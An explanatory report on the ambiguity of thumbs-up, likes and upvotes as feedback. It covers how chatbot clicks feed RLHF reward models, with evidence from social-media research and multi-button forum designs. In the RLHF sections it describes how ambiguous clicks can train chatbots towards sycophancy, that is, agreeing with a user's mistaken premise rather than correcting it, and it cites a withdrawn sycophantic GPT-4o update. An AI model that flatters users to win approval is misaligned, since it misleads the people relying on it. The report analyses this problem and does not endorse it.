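# What raters mean by a thumbs-up, and how the ambiguity affects reward models

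## What is a thumbs-up, and how does it become a training signal?

A thumbs-up is a button beneath a chatbot's answer that lets a reader show approval with one press. Chatbot companies store these presses, use them to compare versions of a product, and sometimes train new models on them. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People judge a model's responses, and engineers use those judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The same method works with other one-step judgments, such as an upvote, a heart, or a choice between two responses. In this report, a click is any of these judgments, including a thumbs-up, and a rater is anyone whose click a company records.

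Some products follow a thumbs-up with a short form that asks for details. A click alone produces the same data whether the person believes the answer, likes how it reads, or is just glad to have it.

### Clicks and raters

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. Thirty-two of the products collected feedback from users, typically as a yes/no vote, and thumbs were the most common form of that vote. Emoji reactions work much the same way. In Meta's assistant, a user holds a finger on a response and picks a heart (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). With star and scale ratings, users grade a single response, say from one to five. In other interfaces, users compare responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*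 (2025) gives several examples: ChatGPT has at times shown users two responses and asked which is better, the public comparison site Arena adds a button for a tie, and Midjourney offers several images and records which one the user picks.

The finer scales mostly don't carry more information into training. Anthropic's early raters placed each comparison on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, but Lambert notes that the reward model's training data kept only which side of the middle each rating fell on. According to *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025), developers typically convert graded answers to two or three values, then fit the reward model in a way that amounts to averaging them. Even if the full scale were kept, it would record only how much the rater approved, not why. Users may not welcome the extra precision either. When Frik and colleagues showed 13 eBay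 users alternative rating formats, participants found five stars unclear in scope, and one complained of "too many shades of gray".

Two kinds of raters work under very different conditions. Paid raters get a task, a set of items and instructions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave RLHF much of its present form. In its experiments, contractors read a description of one or two sentences and then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of video clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. Instructions have since grown longer. Lambert describes contracts in which the buyer and a data vendor agree on intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, and the vendor then delivers comparisons in weekly batches.

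Users have no instructions, and they seldom click. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant, 372 people produced about 36,000 conversation turns over nine weeks and rated roughly 200 of them, or 0.6%. In Meta's assistant, about 0.1% of messages get a heart. Those who do click are a self-selected group. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, lists 42,857 rated interactions for October 2024, of which 75.7% got a thumbs-up. It warns that notably good and notably bad interactions may both be over-represented, so 75.7% can't be taken as the satisfaction rate for Claude's users in general. For the same reason, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) concludes that an unprompted rating probably marks a strong reaction, and that developers should weigh it differently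 from one they asked for.

### A complaint about a fence

Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour has put up an illegal fence. Write a complaint to the council." Response A points out that the fence may be legal, since many places allow fences below a certain height without a permit, and suggests measuring it first. Response B is a firm, tidy complaint that treats the fence as illegal. The user gives B a thumbs-up.

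There are at least five things this could mean:

- The user agrees with B that the neighbour is in the wrong.
- The user thinks the letter is well written, whatever the law turns out to be.
- B is relevant. The user asked for a letter and got one, where A would have started a different conversation.
- The user accepts the framing, meaning the assumptions built into the request. On this view the fence's illegality is settled background, and a letter-writer has no business reopening it.
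- The user is saying thanks.

Accepting the framing looks like agreement, but a paid rater who has never seen the fence can accept the premise for the sake of the task without believing it. The meanings also differ in what would make someone withdraw the thumbs-up. If the fence turned out to be legal, a user who agreed with B would have a reason to withdraw it, but a user who admired the prose would not. Several of the five meanings can apply to one thumbs-up, and the user may not know how much each contributed.

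The fence user's five possible reasons involve different kinds of uncertainty. One is uncertainty about the criterion the rater judges by. Two people can press the same button for the same letter when one is checking whether its accusation is correct and the other whether it reads well.

Another ambiguity is what the click rates. Our user might dislike the letter's last line, which threatens a lawsuit, and still press the thumb for the letter as a whole, or for a conversation that has finally ended. The eBay users whom Frik and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether a thumb below a freshly generated item rated that item or the whole feature, and their readings varied more when a response combined text with recommended listings. Timing also affects which responses get rated. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training chat models on signals from a live product, reports that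 users often skip the thumb on an early clarifying question and press it on the final, concrete answer. If B had begun by asking how high the fence was, the question might have led to a much better letter and received no thumbs-up.

Raters also differ in whether they want the click to thank, vote, report or teach. One user clicks thumbs-up on B out of politeness, while another does so in the hope that the chatbot will write more letters like it. Purpose also affects whether users click at all. When asked to imagine a harmful output or a technical fault, some of the eBay users ignored the thumbs and looked for a way to report the problem, especially if they thought the thumbs were for voting. We can't tell how common this is from thirteen people's responses to imagined problems, but those responses do show that users can have a complaint without clicking thumbs-down.

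Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and sorted human feedback along nine dimensions, two of which are close to purpose and object. "Intent" covers evaluating, instructing, describing, or having no intention at all, and "granularity" ranges from a single step to an agent's entire behaviour. A thumbs-up counts as evaluation, but one meant as a thank-you fits this scheme badly. None of the nine dimensions covers the standard by which the person judged.

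### From click to score

Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games. As an agent acted, people compared short clips of its behavior. Their comparisons were used to train a reward predictor, and the agent learned from the predicted rewards. All three processes ran at the same time. About an hour of human feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without a hand-written reward function. With language models, developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, then train it in three steps.

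The first step is to collect the raters' judgments. For comparisons, each judgment is stored as a preference pair, which consists of one prompt, two responses, and a record of which response the rater chose. The fence request would yield "B chosen, A rejected".

Next, engineers fit the reward model. They commonly take a language model and attach a small final layer that outputs a single number, r, for any prompt and response. To connect these numbers with choices they use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

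P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log P(chosen over rejected) across all the pairs. Each time a rater picks B, training raises r(B) and lowers r(A), and the change is larger when the current scores made that choice less probable. If 70 of 100 raters choose B, the best fit puts r(B) above r(A) by the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85.

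A thumb on a single response has no rejected partner, so engineers fit a yes/no classifier instead:

P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r))

Here r is again a number that the model computes from the conversation and the response. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which is −log P for a response that got the click and −log(1 − P) for one that didn't. Han and colleagues at Meta built such a classifier to predict hearts, using a million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. They raised the share of examples with hearts from about 0.1% to 10% so that the classifier had enough of them to learn from. Every response without a heart counted as a zero, whether the user was angry or was delighted but never opened the emoji menu.

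Single clicks also make it harder to assign credit. In a preference pair, the conversation up to the last response is identical, so it can't explain the choice by itself. A single rating at the end of a long exchange might reflect the last response, an earlier one, or the user's own prompts. Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost by training on single ratings instead of pairs. They took an open Anthropic dataset of preference pairs, kept one response at random from each pair, labelled it 1 or 0 according to whether the rater had preferred it, and trained a classifier on the result. The classifier was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than a reward model trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data.

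That supports the mathematics, but it probably overstates how well the method works. The labels came from raters who had been comparing two final responses, so it was clear what they were judging. This is less clear with thumbs from a live product. *CharacterFlywheel* found that reward models trained on users' signals gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the quality of the last response.

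In the last step, optimisation, the chatbot generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In Meta's version, the chatbot produced four candidates for a prompt and training moved it towards the best-scoring one, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Nobody reads the candidates at this point, because the score stands in for the raters. Training amplifies whatever went into that score, which is how thumbs data could contribute to the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

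Neither formula has a term for why the rater clicked. Each takes a prompt and one or two responses and returns a probability, and the training data supply only a verdict to correct it. The 70 raters who chose B may all have admired the letter, or half may have admired it while the other half were sure the neighbour had broken the law. The best-fitting gap is 0.85 either way. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert lists what a reward model must combine into one number, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface the rater used. Often this does no harm, because one response is better on every criterion that matters. But in the fence request the criteria favour different responses, so the score depends on which criteria the raters happened to use.

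### Ambiguity and random error

Not knowing why a rater clicked is a different problem from random error, which engineers have long allowed for. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95% however large the difference in scores. If people sometimes hit the wrong button at random, more clicks still give a sharper estimate of the same ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a more general result. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice and is missing from the data, including the rater's criterion. Where hidden context acts as independent noise with the same distribution for every response, the fitted scores rank the responses by their average value to the raters. Ambiguity generally breaks that condition.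 Clicks given out of agreement or gratitude favour B over A, and over thousands of conversations they will tend to favour other responses that go along with a user over those that correct one. Collecting more clicks then gives a more precise estimate of a biased ranking, and the optimisation step trains the chatbot towards whatever that ranking favours, whereas random error would mostly have made the training slower and more expensive.

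## What do people mean by a like or an upvote on a forum?

The harm from pooling the meanings depends on which ones people have in mind when they click. Most of the direct evidence comes from social media, where researchers were asking people about their likes and upvotes years before chatbots had thumbs-up buttons.

### Likes between people

For *One Click, Many Meanings* (2016), Hayes, Carr and Wohn held focus groups with 25 people and interviewed 26 to learn why people click and how they interpret the clicks they receive. They call likes, favourites and upvotes "paralinguistic digital affordances", meaning one-click cues that serve some of the same purposes as a nod or a tone of voice in speech. They found both faithful uses, which follow the designers' intent, and ironic uses, which depart from it, whether or not they are sarcastic. They conclude that a click may reveal as much about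 the relationship between sender and receiver as about the post. Their data date from around October 2014, when people used Facebook's Like for responses that they can now express with several different reactions.

The person who receives a like also has to guess what it means. In *As social support* (2016), Carr, Wohn and Hayes examined how that guess varies with the poster's goal, the closeness of the two people, and whether the like seems automatic. They found that people interpret the same cue in their own ways when it comes from different senders in different situations. The same team surveyed 323 US adults for *How Affective Is a "like"?* (2016), and respondents felt supported by likes and upvotes even when the click had no implicit meaning. A receiver may therefore feel support that the sender didn't intend.

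The philosopher Lucy McDonald argues in *Please Like This Paper* (2021) that a like has no fixed content. People don't argue about whether particular likes are truthful, as they do about posts, and she reasons that they would if a like meant "I like this". People also like posts about deaths, such as the Instagram post announcing the death of the actor Chadwick Boseman, which had over 19 million likes by March 2021. In her view, likes do have a constant social function. They show the poster that someone has seen the post, and they support the poster's self-image, much as a smile would. Judges in Zurich, by contrast, ruled that liking a defamatory post could itself be defamation, because the like endorses the post and spreads it.

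McDonald's account fits friends best, some of whom like each other's posts out of duty and barely read them. But Hayes and colleagues found that likes do more than keep people in touch. On sites where people mostly read posts by strangers, a post's content should matter more in whether they like it.

### Favourites on Twitter

In *More than Liking and Bookmarking?* (2014), Meier, Elsweiler and Wilson surveyed 606 Twitter users about the favourite button, which was then a star. Of these users, 395 knew about the button and 290 had used it. The researchers asked why people favourited tweets in general. They also asked each person to paste in the last tweet they had favourited and explain why they had favourited it, so that the answers would depend less on memory. This produced 331 usable reasons, which the researchers sorted using a list of 25 motives, often giving one answer several labels.

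People gave liking as a reason for favouriting a tweet in 206 of the 331 answers (62%), bookmarking in 75 (23%), and signalling agreement or approval in 27 (8%). In 28 answers, people said that the tweet matched their own opinion, which is close to agreement. In 31, they mentioned who wrote the tweet, such as a relative or a celebrity. Some users were trying to win a competition, and three had pressed the star by accident. One person had asked a question, received several answers, and favourited them all to avoid replying.

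Much of this variety falls under "liking". One respondent favourited "Something that a friend posts that i really like or agree with", which mentions the author, liking the content and agreeing with it. The results include no hostile motives, but this may be because of the method. Meier told the Daily Dot that the team had not considered "hate-favoriting" and relied only on what respondents said.

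Gorrell and Bontcheva (2014), in *Classifying Twitter Favorites*, didn't ask users anything. They took 15,178 favourites from 382 users and inferred the type of each from the tweet and the user's connection to it. Leaving out tweets not in English, the shares were:

| Type | What the tweet looked like | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Like | Content the user seemed to appreciate (the default) | 60% |
| Bookmark | Described or linked to something from a third party | 15% |
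| Conversational | Part of an exchange, often addressed to the user | 14% |
| Self-promotion | Written by the user | 9% |
| Thanks | Mentioned the user favourably | 2% |

Liking comes out at about 60% in both Twitter studies, but the figures measure different things. Meier's respondents could give several reasons, whereas "like" in the second study is roughly what remains after the more recognisable types are removed. Agreement isn't in the table because it's impossible to tell from a tweet's text whether a reader agreed with it. Engineers can't tell from a log of chatbot clicks whether users agreed with a response either.

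Gorrell and Bontcheva also trained a classifier to sort the favourites automatically. It matched the human labels 85% of the time, not far below the 92% agreement between human annotators. Despite this overall accuracy, it almost completely missed thanks, a rare meaning. It recognised only one of the 212 favourites that the annotator had labelled as thanks, and put 141 of the others under conversation and 59 under liking.

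Their most useful finding for interpreting clicks is that half of the users put at least 75% of their favourites into a single type. Much of the ambiguity in a collection of favourites comes from mixing different people's habits, so recording who clicked could help reduce it.

### Upvotes on Reddit

On Reddit, votes also decide how prominently the site displays a post or comment. Priestley and Mesoudi (2015), in *Do Online Voting Patterns Reflect Evolved Features of Human Cognition?*, asked 489 Reddit users to rate 29 possible influences on their votes from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Wanting others to see the content had the highest mean, 4.27. Relevance and following the forum's rules averaged 3.71, and disagreement, as a reason to downvote, averaged 2.69. Priestley and Mesoudi point out that the top answer isn't very informative, since the purpose of voting is to make content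 visible. It doesn't explain why a voter wants others to see something.

In *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics*, Lu (2026) showed 180 participants a request for advice about a family conflict and one of four versions of a reply, which they could upvote, downvote or leave alone. The 147 who upvoted had to choose one reason: 56 (38%) agreed with the advice, 47 (32%) found it valuable and 39 (27%) liked it. Only one chose making the advice more visible, the motive Priestley and Mesoudi found most important. This is probably because people forced to give one reason name whatever made the advice worth showing to others.

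Some upvoters also had reservations. One wrote, "I think it is comforting but not that helpful," and another agreed with only part of the advice. Among the 22 people who didn't vote, some had no strong opinion, others thought the advice was poor, and one felt it was harsh to rate a heartfelt response with an icon. An analyst who saw only the votes would count 147 approvals and 11 objections, and would miss the critics who didn't vote.

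A friendly tone may also attract votes. In an earlier analysis of 6,621 Reddit advice comments, Lu found that encouragement and personal background were the features most strongly associated with higher scores. In the experiment, adding both to the reply without changing the advice raised the average rating for how well the advice suited the problem from 5.27 to 5.84 out of 7. Ratings of whether the advice could help solve the problem stayed at about 5. The experiment covered one family conflict and only native English speakers, so the size of the effect may not hold elsewhere.

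Upvotes are still somewhat useful as a sign of quality. *The Language of Approval* (2025) estimates the causal effect of wording on feedback in Reddit communities, and finds that readable text, precise wording and comparisons improve a post's chances of positive feedback. This fits earlier surveys in which users said they valued content quality most.

*Consumers and Curators* (2017) used logs of Reddit users' activity and found that only about 17% of participants opened a post's content or comments before at least 80% of their votes. Many votes on posts must therefore have been judgments of the headline.

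### Reddit's written rule

In its guidelines, known as the Reddiquette, Reddit asks users to upvote what contributes to the discussion and not to downvote something just because they dislike it. A downvote is meant for people who are "not contributing to the community dialogue or discussion".

Priestley and Mesoudi's survey gives some idea of how well the rule works. Participants voted on 15 Reddit comments and briefly explained their votes before answering the rating questions. In *What gets upvoted and downvoted on reddit?*, Priestley (2014) reports that both agreement and disagreement were common in the explanations for opinionated comments. Yet when asked what usually influenced their votes, the same people rated disagreement below the midpoint of the scale. They may have been unwilling to admit its influence, or the rule may restrain some downvotes. The written explanations suggest that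 the first reading is at least partly right. Many participants came from a forum about how Reddit works, so they probably knew the rule better than most users do.

Even if nobody downvoted comments out of disagreement, scores would still reflect agreement. If everyone who agrees with a comment upvotes it and everyone who disagrees abstains, the total still rises with the number of people who agree. Lu's results suggest this pattern. Agreement was the most common reason for an upvote, and none of the 11 downvoters chose disagreement as their reason, though 11 people are too few to prove much.

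On the forum r/unpopularopinion, the rule is to upvote unpopular opinions and downvote popular ones. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) includes interviews with the forum's users. One user knew the rule but didn't downvote popular opinions. In another passage, a user describes upvoting posts they agree with and usually downvoting the rest, while trying to stay "relatively impartial".

The rule fails for practical reasons. The reminder is a tooltip, which Reddit's redesigned site and mobile app don't show. People who aren't members of the forum can vote, and they bring habits from the rest of Reddit, where an upvote means "show me more of this". Following the rule can also be unpleasant, because voters may have to promote views they find offensive. The rule is also nearly impossible to enforce, since a vote cast for the wrong reason looks like any other.

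Downvoters on the programming site Stack Overflow report motives closer to the official ones. The company invited a random 10% of people who clicked the downvote icon to take a survey, and got 1,455 responses. According to Stack Overflow, the two main motives were improving content quality and reducing noise, and most people downvoted because a post was unclear, unhelpful, or showed too little research. People mostly downvoted questions to inform the author, and answers to inform other users.

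It may help that people can run a programming answer and see whether it works. But these voters are again describing their own motives, on a site where quality is the respectable reason to give. Some voters also have reasons unconnected to the post. In a separate survey for *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (2020), 12.9% of those who voted said they did so partly to earn the site's voting badges.

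### The influence of earlier votes

Votes also depend on the votes already on display. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social influence bias* (2013) with a randomised experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, because popular comments may attract more upvotes simply by being better. Over five months, they gave some of 101,281 new comments an artificial upvote, gave others an artificial downvote, and left the rest alone. Users viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them 308,515 times, according to UPI (2013).

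The next person to see a comment with the fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next viewer of an untreated comment. MIT News reports that these comments ended with average ratings 25% higher and were 30% more likely to reach a very high score. A fake downvote attracted some further downvotes, but other users' upvotes cancelled these out. The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news.

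A fake upvote could have raised scores just by attracting people who upvote everything. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could check this because they observed the same users repeatedly. They found little sign that the fake upvote had attracted a different kind of voter. It did draw more votes, but it also changed the proportion of upvotes within groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change in opinion.

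The upvote result has held up better than the downvote one. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) repeated the experiment on Reddit posts. One random upvote again raised the average score, but one random downvote lowered it, and later votes didn't fully correct this. Reddit uses scores to order what people see, so an early vote may work partly by changing how many people see the post. That difference in visibility can't explain the 32% effect on the next viewer in the original experiment.

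People seem largely unaware of this influence. Priestley and Mesoudi's respondents gave existing votes an average importance of 1.66 out of 5, among the lowest of all the influences. Existing votes may change what people think of the content before they decide how to vote. In *Curiosity Is Contagious*, participants were more curious about questions shown with high upvote counts than about those shown with low counts, by 0.46 points on the rating scale. The counts also affected how useful they judged the questions to be.

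Early votes come from a small group, which makes their influence more worrying. In a questionnaire of about 2,160 people for *GuessTheKarma* (2018), 63.4% said they voted on Reddit, but only 12.9% voted in the section for new posts.

### What carries over to chatbots

Stars and upvotes are as ambiguous as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's response, but the share of each motive has to be measured separately among chatbot users. Agreement accounts for 8% of answers in the Twitter survey and 38% of upvotes in Lu's experiment, and the gap reflects the site, the material and the way the researchers asked.

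About half of the users in *Consumers and Curators* voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions, which is comparable to the rates for chatbots. Chatbot users, like forum users, may also rate for reasons that don't match how their ratings are used. RLHF treats a thumbs-up as a reason to produce more responses of the same kind, but only one of Lu's 147 upvoters gave wanting to see more such advice as the main reason. Others may have wanted it too, since each person could choose only one answer.

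Chatbot ratings mostly lack the audience that forum votes have. A chatbot user normally rates a response in private, with no tally beside the button, and the click doesn't move the answer up a page for other readers. Herding of the kind Muchnik and colleagues measured therefore has no obvious way to affect these ratings, and users have little reason to click so that others will see the content.

A chatbot's reply also has no human author. The user who gave a thumbs-up to the letter about the fence wasn't trying to keep up a friendship with whoever wrote it. McDonald sets aside likes for corporate posts because it isn't clear that a company has the kind of self-image a like can support, and the same doubt applies to a chatbot. If motives to do with the author matter less, agreement and quality should account for a larger share of the clicks. Users may also be more willing to give a thumbs-down,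 since some of Lu's participants held back to spare the person giving the advice. But some people are polite to chatbots, so gratitude and tact may still affect ratings.

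## Do separate buttons separate the meanings?

Several websites have changed their buttons to try to separate the agreement, praise and thanks that a single button collects. The easiest change is to keep the single button and relabel it.

### A different word on the button

Stroud, Muddiman and Scacco, in *Like, Recommend, or Respect?*, tested whether the word on a button matters on news sites. They had already surveyed 123 people who had clicked "like" or "recommend" on a news article or political site. Respondents' reasons included sharing information, marking something as high quality, and agreeing with it. The researchers suspected that the word "Like" makes readers judge a political comment by whether they agree with it rather than by how good it is.

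For the experiment, described in the Center for Media Engagement's 2013 report *Engagement Buttons*, the researchers recruited 780 US adults online. They asked participants for their views on gay rights or on right-to-work laws, which let employees keep a job without paying union dues. Each person then read a news story about either a right-to-work law in Michigan or a Republican lesbian's perspective. Below the story were eight comments, four left-leaning and four right-leaning. A third of the participants saw a "Like" button beside each comment, a third saw "Recommend" and a third saw "Respect". The vote counts beside the buttons started at the same numbers for everyone.

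Whatever the label, people clicked more on comments they agreed with. The effect of "Respect" depended on the topic and on which side the comment took:

| Comments | What happened with "Respect" |
|---|---|
| Against right-to-work laws | No difference from the other labels |
| For right-to-work laws | Supporters and opponents of the laws differed less in their clicks than with "Like" |
| For gay rights | More clicks whatever the reader believed: 1.69 per person, against 1.02 for "Like" and 1.13 for "Recommend" |
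| Against gay rights | More clicks from people who support gay rights, and about as many from people who oppose them |

The clearest result is for the comments in favour of right-to-work laws. The researchers estimated how steeply clicks rose with a person's support for the laws, measured on a five-point scale. The slope was 0.69 with "Like" and about 0.22 with "Respect", so using "Respect" removed roughly two-thirds of the link between agreeing and clicking. The evidence is weaker for the comments against gay rights, where the link almost disappeared with "Respect" but the difference from "Like" was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

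UT Austin News' *‘Respect’ Button is Better for Democracy Than ‘Like’ Button, Study Finds* (2013) put the result more strongly, reporting that some participants were up to 50% more willing to click "Respect" on opposing comments. That figure is a best case. The label made no difference for one of the four sets of comments, and for another it raised clicks from everyone, including people who already agreed. The Texas Tribune did have a "respect" button on its opinion site, TribTalk, according to *Bringing Respect to a Like Fight*, Community Signal's podcast interview with Stroud.

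Each participant saw only one label, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same person would respect a comment without liking it. A "Respect" click is also ambiguous, since it could be for the argument, the commenter's courage in making it, or a view the reader shares. Renaming the button changed the mixture of meanings, but an analyst with only the clicks still couldn't tell which meaning each reader intended.

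### Two votes on one comment

In 2022 LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, gave readers two separate votes on every new comment. About two months later the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, copied the system.

The overall vote is meant to show whether the voter thinks a comment contributes to the conversation and wants to see more like it. The agreement vote is meant to show whether the voter agrees with what the comment says. The overall vote affects where the comment appears on the page and its author's karma, a running total based on the votes a user receives. The agreement vote changes only the displayed agreement score. Users can cast either vote at normal or extra strength, and strong votes from users with a lot of karma count for more, so neither score is a simple count of voters. One LessWrong user was baffled when a single vote produced an agreement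 score of −10.

The developers wanted people to be able to vote on the quality of a comment whether or not they agreed with its conclusion. On the EA Forum, one supporter of the change was tired of getting downvotes for supplying useful information on the unpopular side of an argument. With two votes, a rater who had never seen the fence could approve of the fence letter's writing and leave the agreement vote blank.

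Voters still have a reason to use the overall vote to show agreement. If only that vote moves comments up the page, people who want their own side at the top will keep giving it overall votes. A LessWrong user made this point, half joking, when the site introduced the system. Others thought agreement should affect the ranking. When someone asks a factual question, the comment most worth reading is usually the one with the right answer, and agreement from knowledgeable readers helps to identify it.

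In an early trial, one user expected the left-hand vote to mean agreement and the right-hand one to mean good standards, nearly the reverse of the design. Some users found it tiring to make two judgments about every comment and to keep working out how they differed, and one planned to ignore the second vote. Others found it a relief to record the two judgments separately.

Users also disputed what "agree" refers to. In one EA Forum comment, a user suggested nudging Jeff Bezos to broaden his charitable causes, arguing that climate change is far from neglected. Another user was puzzled by several disagreement votes, because the point about climate change is close to a truism within effective altruism. Someone then pointed out that the voters might have been objecting to unsolicited outreach to billionaires. The score didn't show which claim they had rejected. A one-sentence comment can have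 the same problem. If someone writes "I find this confusing", an agreement vote might mean "so do I" or "I believe that you do".

Some LessWrong users wanted the labels "true" and "false" instead, so that the vote would be about facts rather than group membership. An earlier trial on the site had used those labels, and one user had asked for "agree" and "disagree" because calling someone's sincere opinion false felt unpleasant. Many comments contain opinions, jokes or proposals, which are hard to label "true" or "false".

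### How closely the two scores move together

If the second vote fully separated agreement from approval, the two scores could still be related, but we would expect many comments to score high on one and low on the other. *Overall karma vs agreement karma*, an EA Forum post from the system's first year, looks for such comments and finds a strong relationship between the scores, with a few outliers. The search began when someone shared a comment that readers had agreed with but heavily downvoted, and that comment turned out to be the best example of its kind.

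The replies to the post explain the relationship in different ways. Voters may overrate the quality of comments they agree with, a halo effect in which an overall impression colours judgments on supposedly separate questions. Or agreement and quality may really go together, because people tend to agree with what is true and true comments tend to be more useful. Both explanations could be true, but only the first would suggest that people are voting badly.

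The remaining explanation is that some comments attract more voters than others. Suppose that 60% of voters approve of a comment and 60% agree with it, and that these judgments are independent. If 10 people each cast both votes at a weight of one, the comment scores +2 on both. With 100 voters, it scores +20 on both. Across many such comments, the two scores would rise together even if a person's overall vote didn't predict their agreement vote. An analyst would therefore need both votes from each person, not just the EA Forum's totals, to tell how far users separate the two questions.

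One reader noticed that the comments with the highest agreement scores all defended against questioning or criticism, mostly of leading people in effective altruism or something they had done. Some of those agreement votes may have expressed solidarity more than a judgment that the comment was accurate.

Displaying the two scores may also make them more similar. Muchnik and colleagues' fake upvotes changed how later readers voted, and both forums show the existing totals before the comment. In *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, TurnTrout proposes hiding both scores for the first hour and moving them below the text. TurnTrout later warmed, in the discussion, to a compromise that keeps karma at the top and moves agreement to the bottom. A high karma score might lead readers to expect a good comment, but it should have less influence on whether they agree with it.

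One of the site's developers replied that people read only a minority of what they scroll past and need karma to choose what to read. The developer also wanted the two numbers side by side so that newcomers would learn that the site distinguishes approval from agreement. Someone suggested a randomised test, and one reply was that hundreds of hours spent on such tests had produced almost nothing useful. How much the display contributes to the correlation remains unknown.

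Even so, the exceptions are useful. If a comment has high karma but low agreement, its karma probably didn't come from readers who shared its opinion. Users of both forums asked for a way to sort by this combination, hoping to find good arguments they hadn't seen before. A single score wouldn't distinguish these comments from ones that readers simply agreed with.

### Longer lists of reasons

LessWrong tried a more elaborate ballot before it settled on two votes. *Open Thread* (jimrandomh, 2022) introduced a trial that kept the usual overall vote and added four scales: true or false, hits the mark or misses the point, clear or muddled, and seeks truth or seeks conflict. Users could also add emoji for scepticism, enthusiasm, surprise and empathy. The ballot was partly meant to teach users, including those who opened it but rarely voted, what the site's developers thought made a good comment.

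Several users found the ballot overwhelming. One complained that it slowed down voting and reading and added little that a reader couldn't learn from the comment itself. Another called the scales "far too correlated" to be worth separating. A defender replied that the scales measure different things, since a muddled comment can still be true. But the same person had trouble telling "hits the mark" from "true", and noticed that "misses the point" isn't really the opposite of either. Someone else thought the system would mainly help newcomers, who get few votes and fewer replies to learn from.

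The emoji were ambiguous even with labels. A user who received several hearts couldn't tell whether people meant empathy, which was the heart's label, or love for the comment, which is what a heart means on other sites. People kept using hearts as they did on those sites, much as Reddit users bring their voting habits to r/unpopularopinion.

Slashdot, a technology news site, has used labels for much longer. It gives some of its regular readers a few moderation points at a time, and they use each point by giving a comment a label. Labels such as Insightful, Informative, Interesting and Funny add one to the comment's score, while Offtopic, Flamebait, Troll and Redundant subtract one. Readers can then change how much each label counts, so someone who dislikes jokes can give Funny a penalty. Slashdot has also excluded Funny from the karma it awards to authors. The site therefore keeps amusement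 separate from other kinds of approval after the vote, and the distinction affects what people see.

Slashdot has no label for agreement, however. Its guidelines tell moderators not to mark a comment down because they disagree with it, much as Reddit's do. A moderator who shares a commenter's opinion can sincerely label the comment Insightful, and the label won't show how much the shared opinion influenced that choice. Moderators can also choose Underrated or Overrated, which change the score without giving any reason except that it was too low or too high.

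In Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, volunteers write short notes on posts that may mislead people. Other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, then tick reasons for their rating. Reasons for rating a note helpful include good sources, clear and neutral language, and directly addressing the post's claim, while reasons for rating it unhelpful include errors, poor sources and opinion. Raters can also say that the post didn't need a note. This option is unusual because it lets them reject the premise of the exercise without criticising the writing, which is similar to rejecting a question's framing.

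X's algorithm uses people's rating histories to estimate their viewpoints, then detects agreement by looking for notes that people with different viewpoints rate as helpful, without relying on the reasons they tick. X usually doesn't show a note that only one side likes. The reasons have a smaller role, though enough complaints of certain kinds can stop a note from appearing. People rate a note before they tick reasons, so some of the reasons may be justifications for a judgment they had already made.

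### Facebook's reactions

In 2016 Facebook added Love, Haha, Wow, Sad and Angry to its Like button, but people can use only one reaction per post. A reader who finds a news story sad and agrees with the person sharing it has to choose which to record, whereas a LessWrong reader can cast both votes.

*Assessing the cognitive and communicative properties of Facebook Reactions and Likes* (2020) surveyed 255 people aged 18 to 24 about the expanded set of buttons. Respondents said they meant all the buttons except Angry more literally than not. They said they used the newer reactions more deliberately than Likes, but that their Likes followed the designers' intent more closely than the reactions did as a group. Choosing a reaction more deliberately apparently didn't make people use it more literally.

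Even a specific button like Facebook's Haha can have several meanings. *Schadenfreude in the Digital Public Sphere* (2026) compared reactions with comments on 10,970 Facebook posts by news outlets in India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Posts whose comments showed more schadenfreude, or pleasure at someone else's misfortune, also tended to have a larger share of Haha among their emotional reactions (rank correlation 0.43). General hostility in the comments had almost no such relationship with Haha (0.07). So Haha partly measures laughing at people, but with a correlation of 0.43, many Haha reactions could still be ordinary amusement. The people who commented also weren't necessarily the people who reacted.

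According to internal documents that the Washington Post reported on in October 2021, Facebook's ranking system gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a Like starting in 2017, because posts that drew many reactions tended to keep people engaged. Someone might click Angry because of the event a post described or because the post itself was false or offensive, but either click helped spread the post. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

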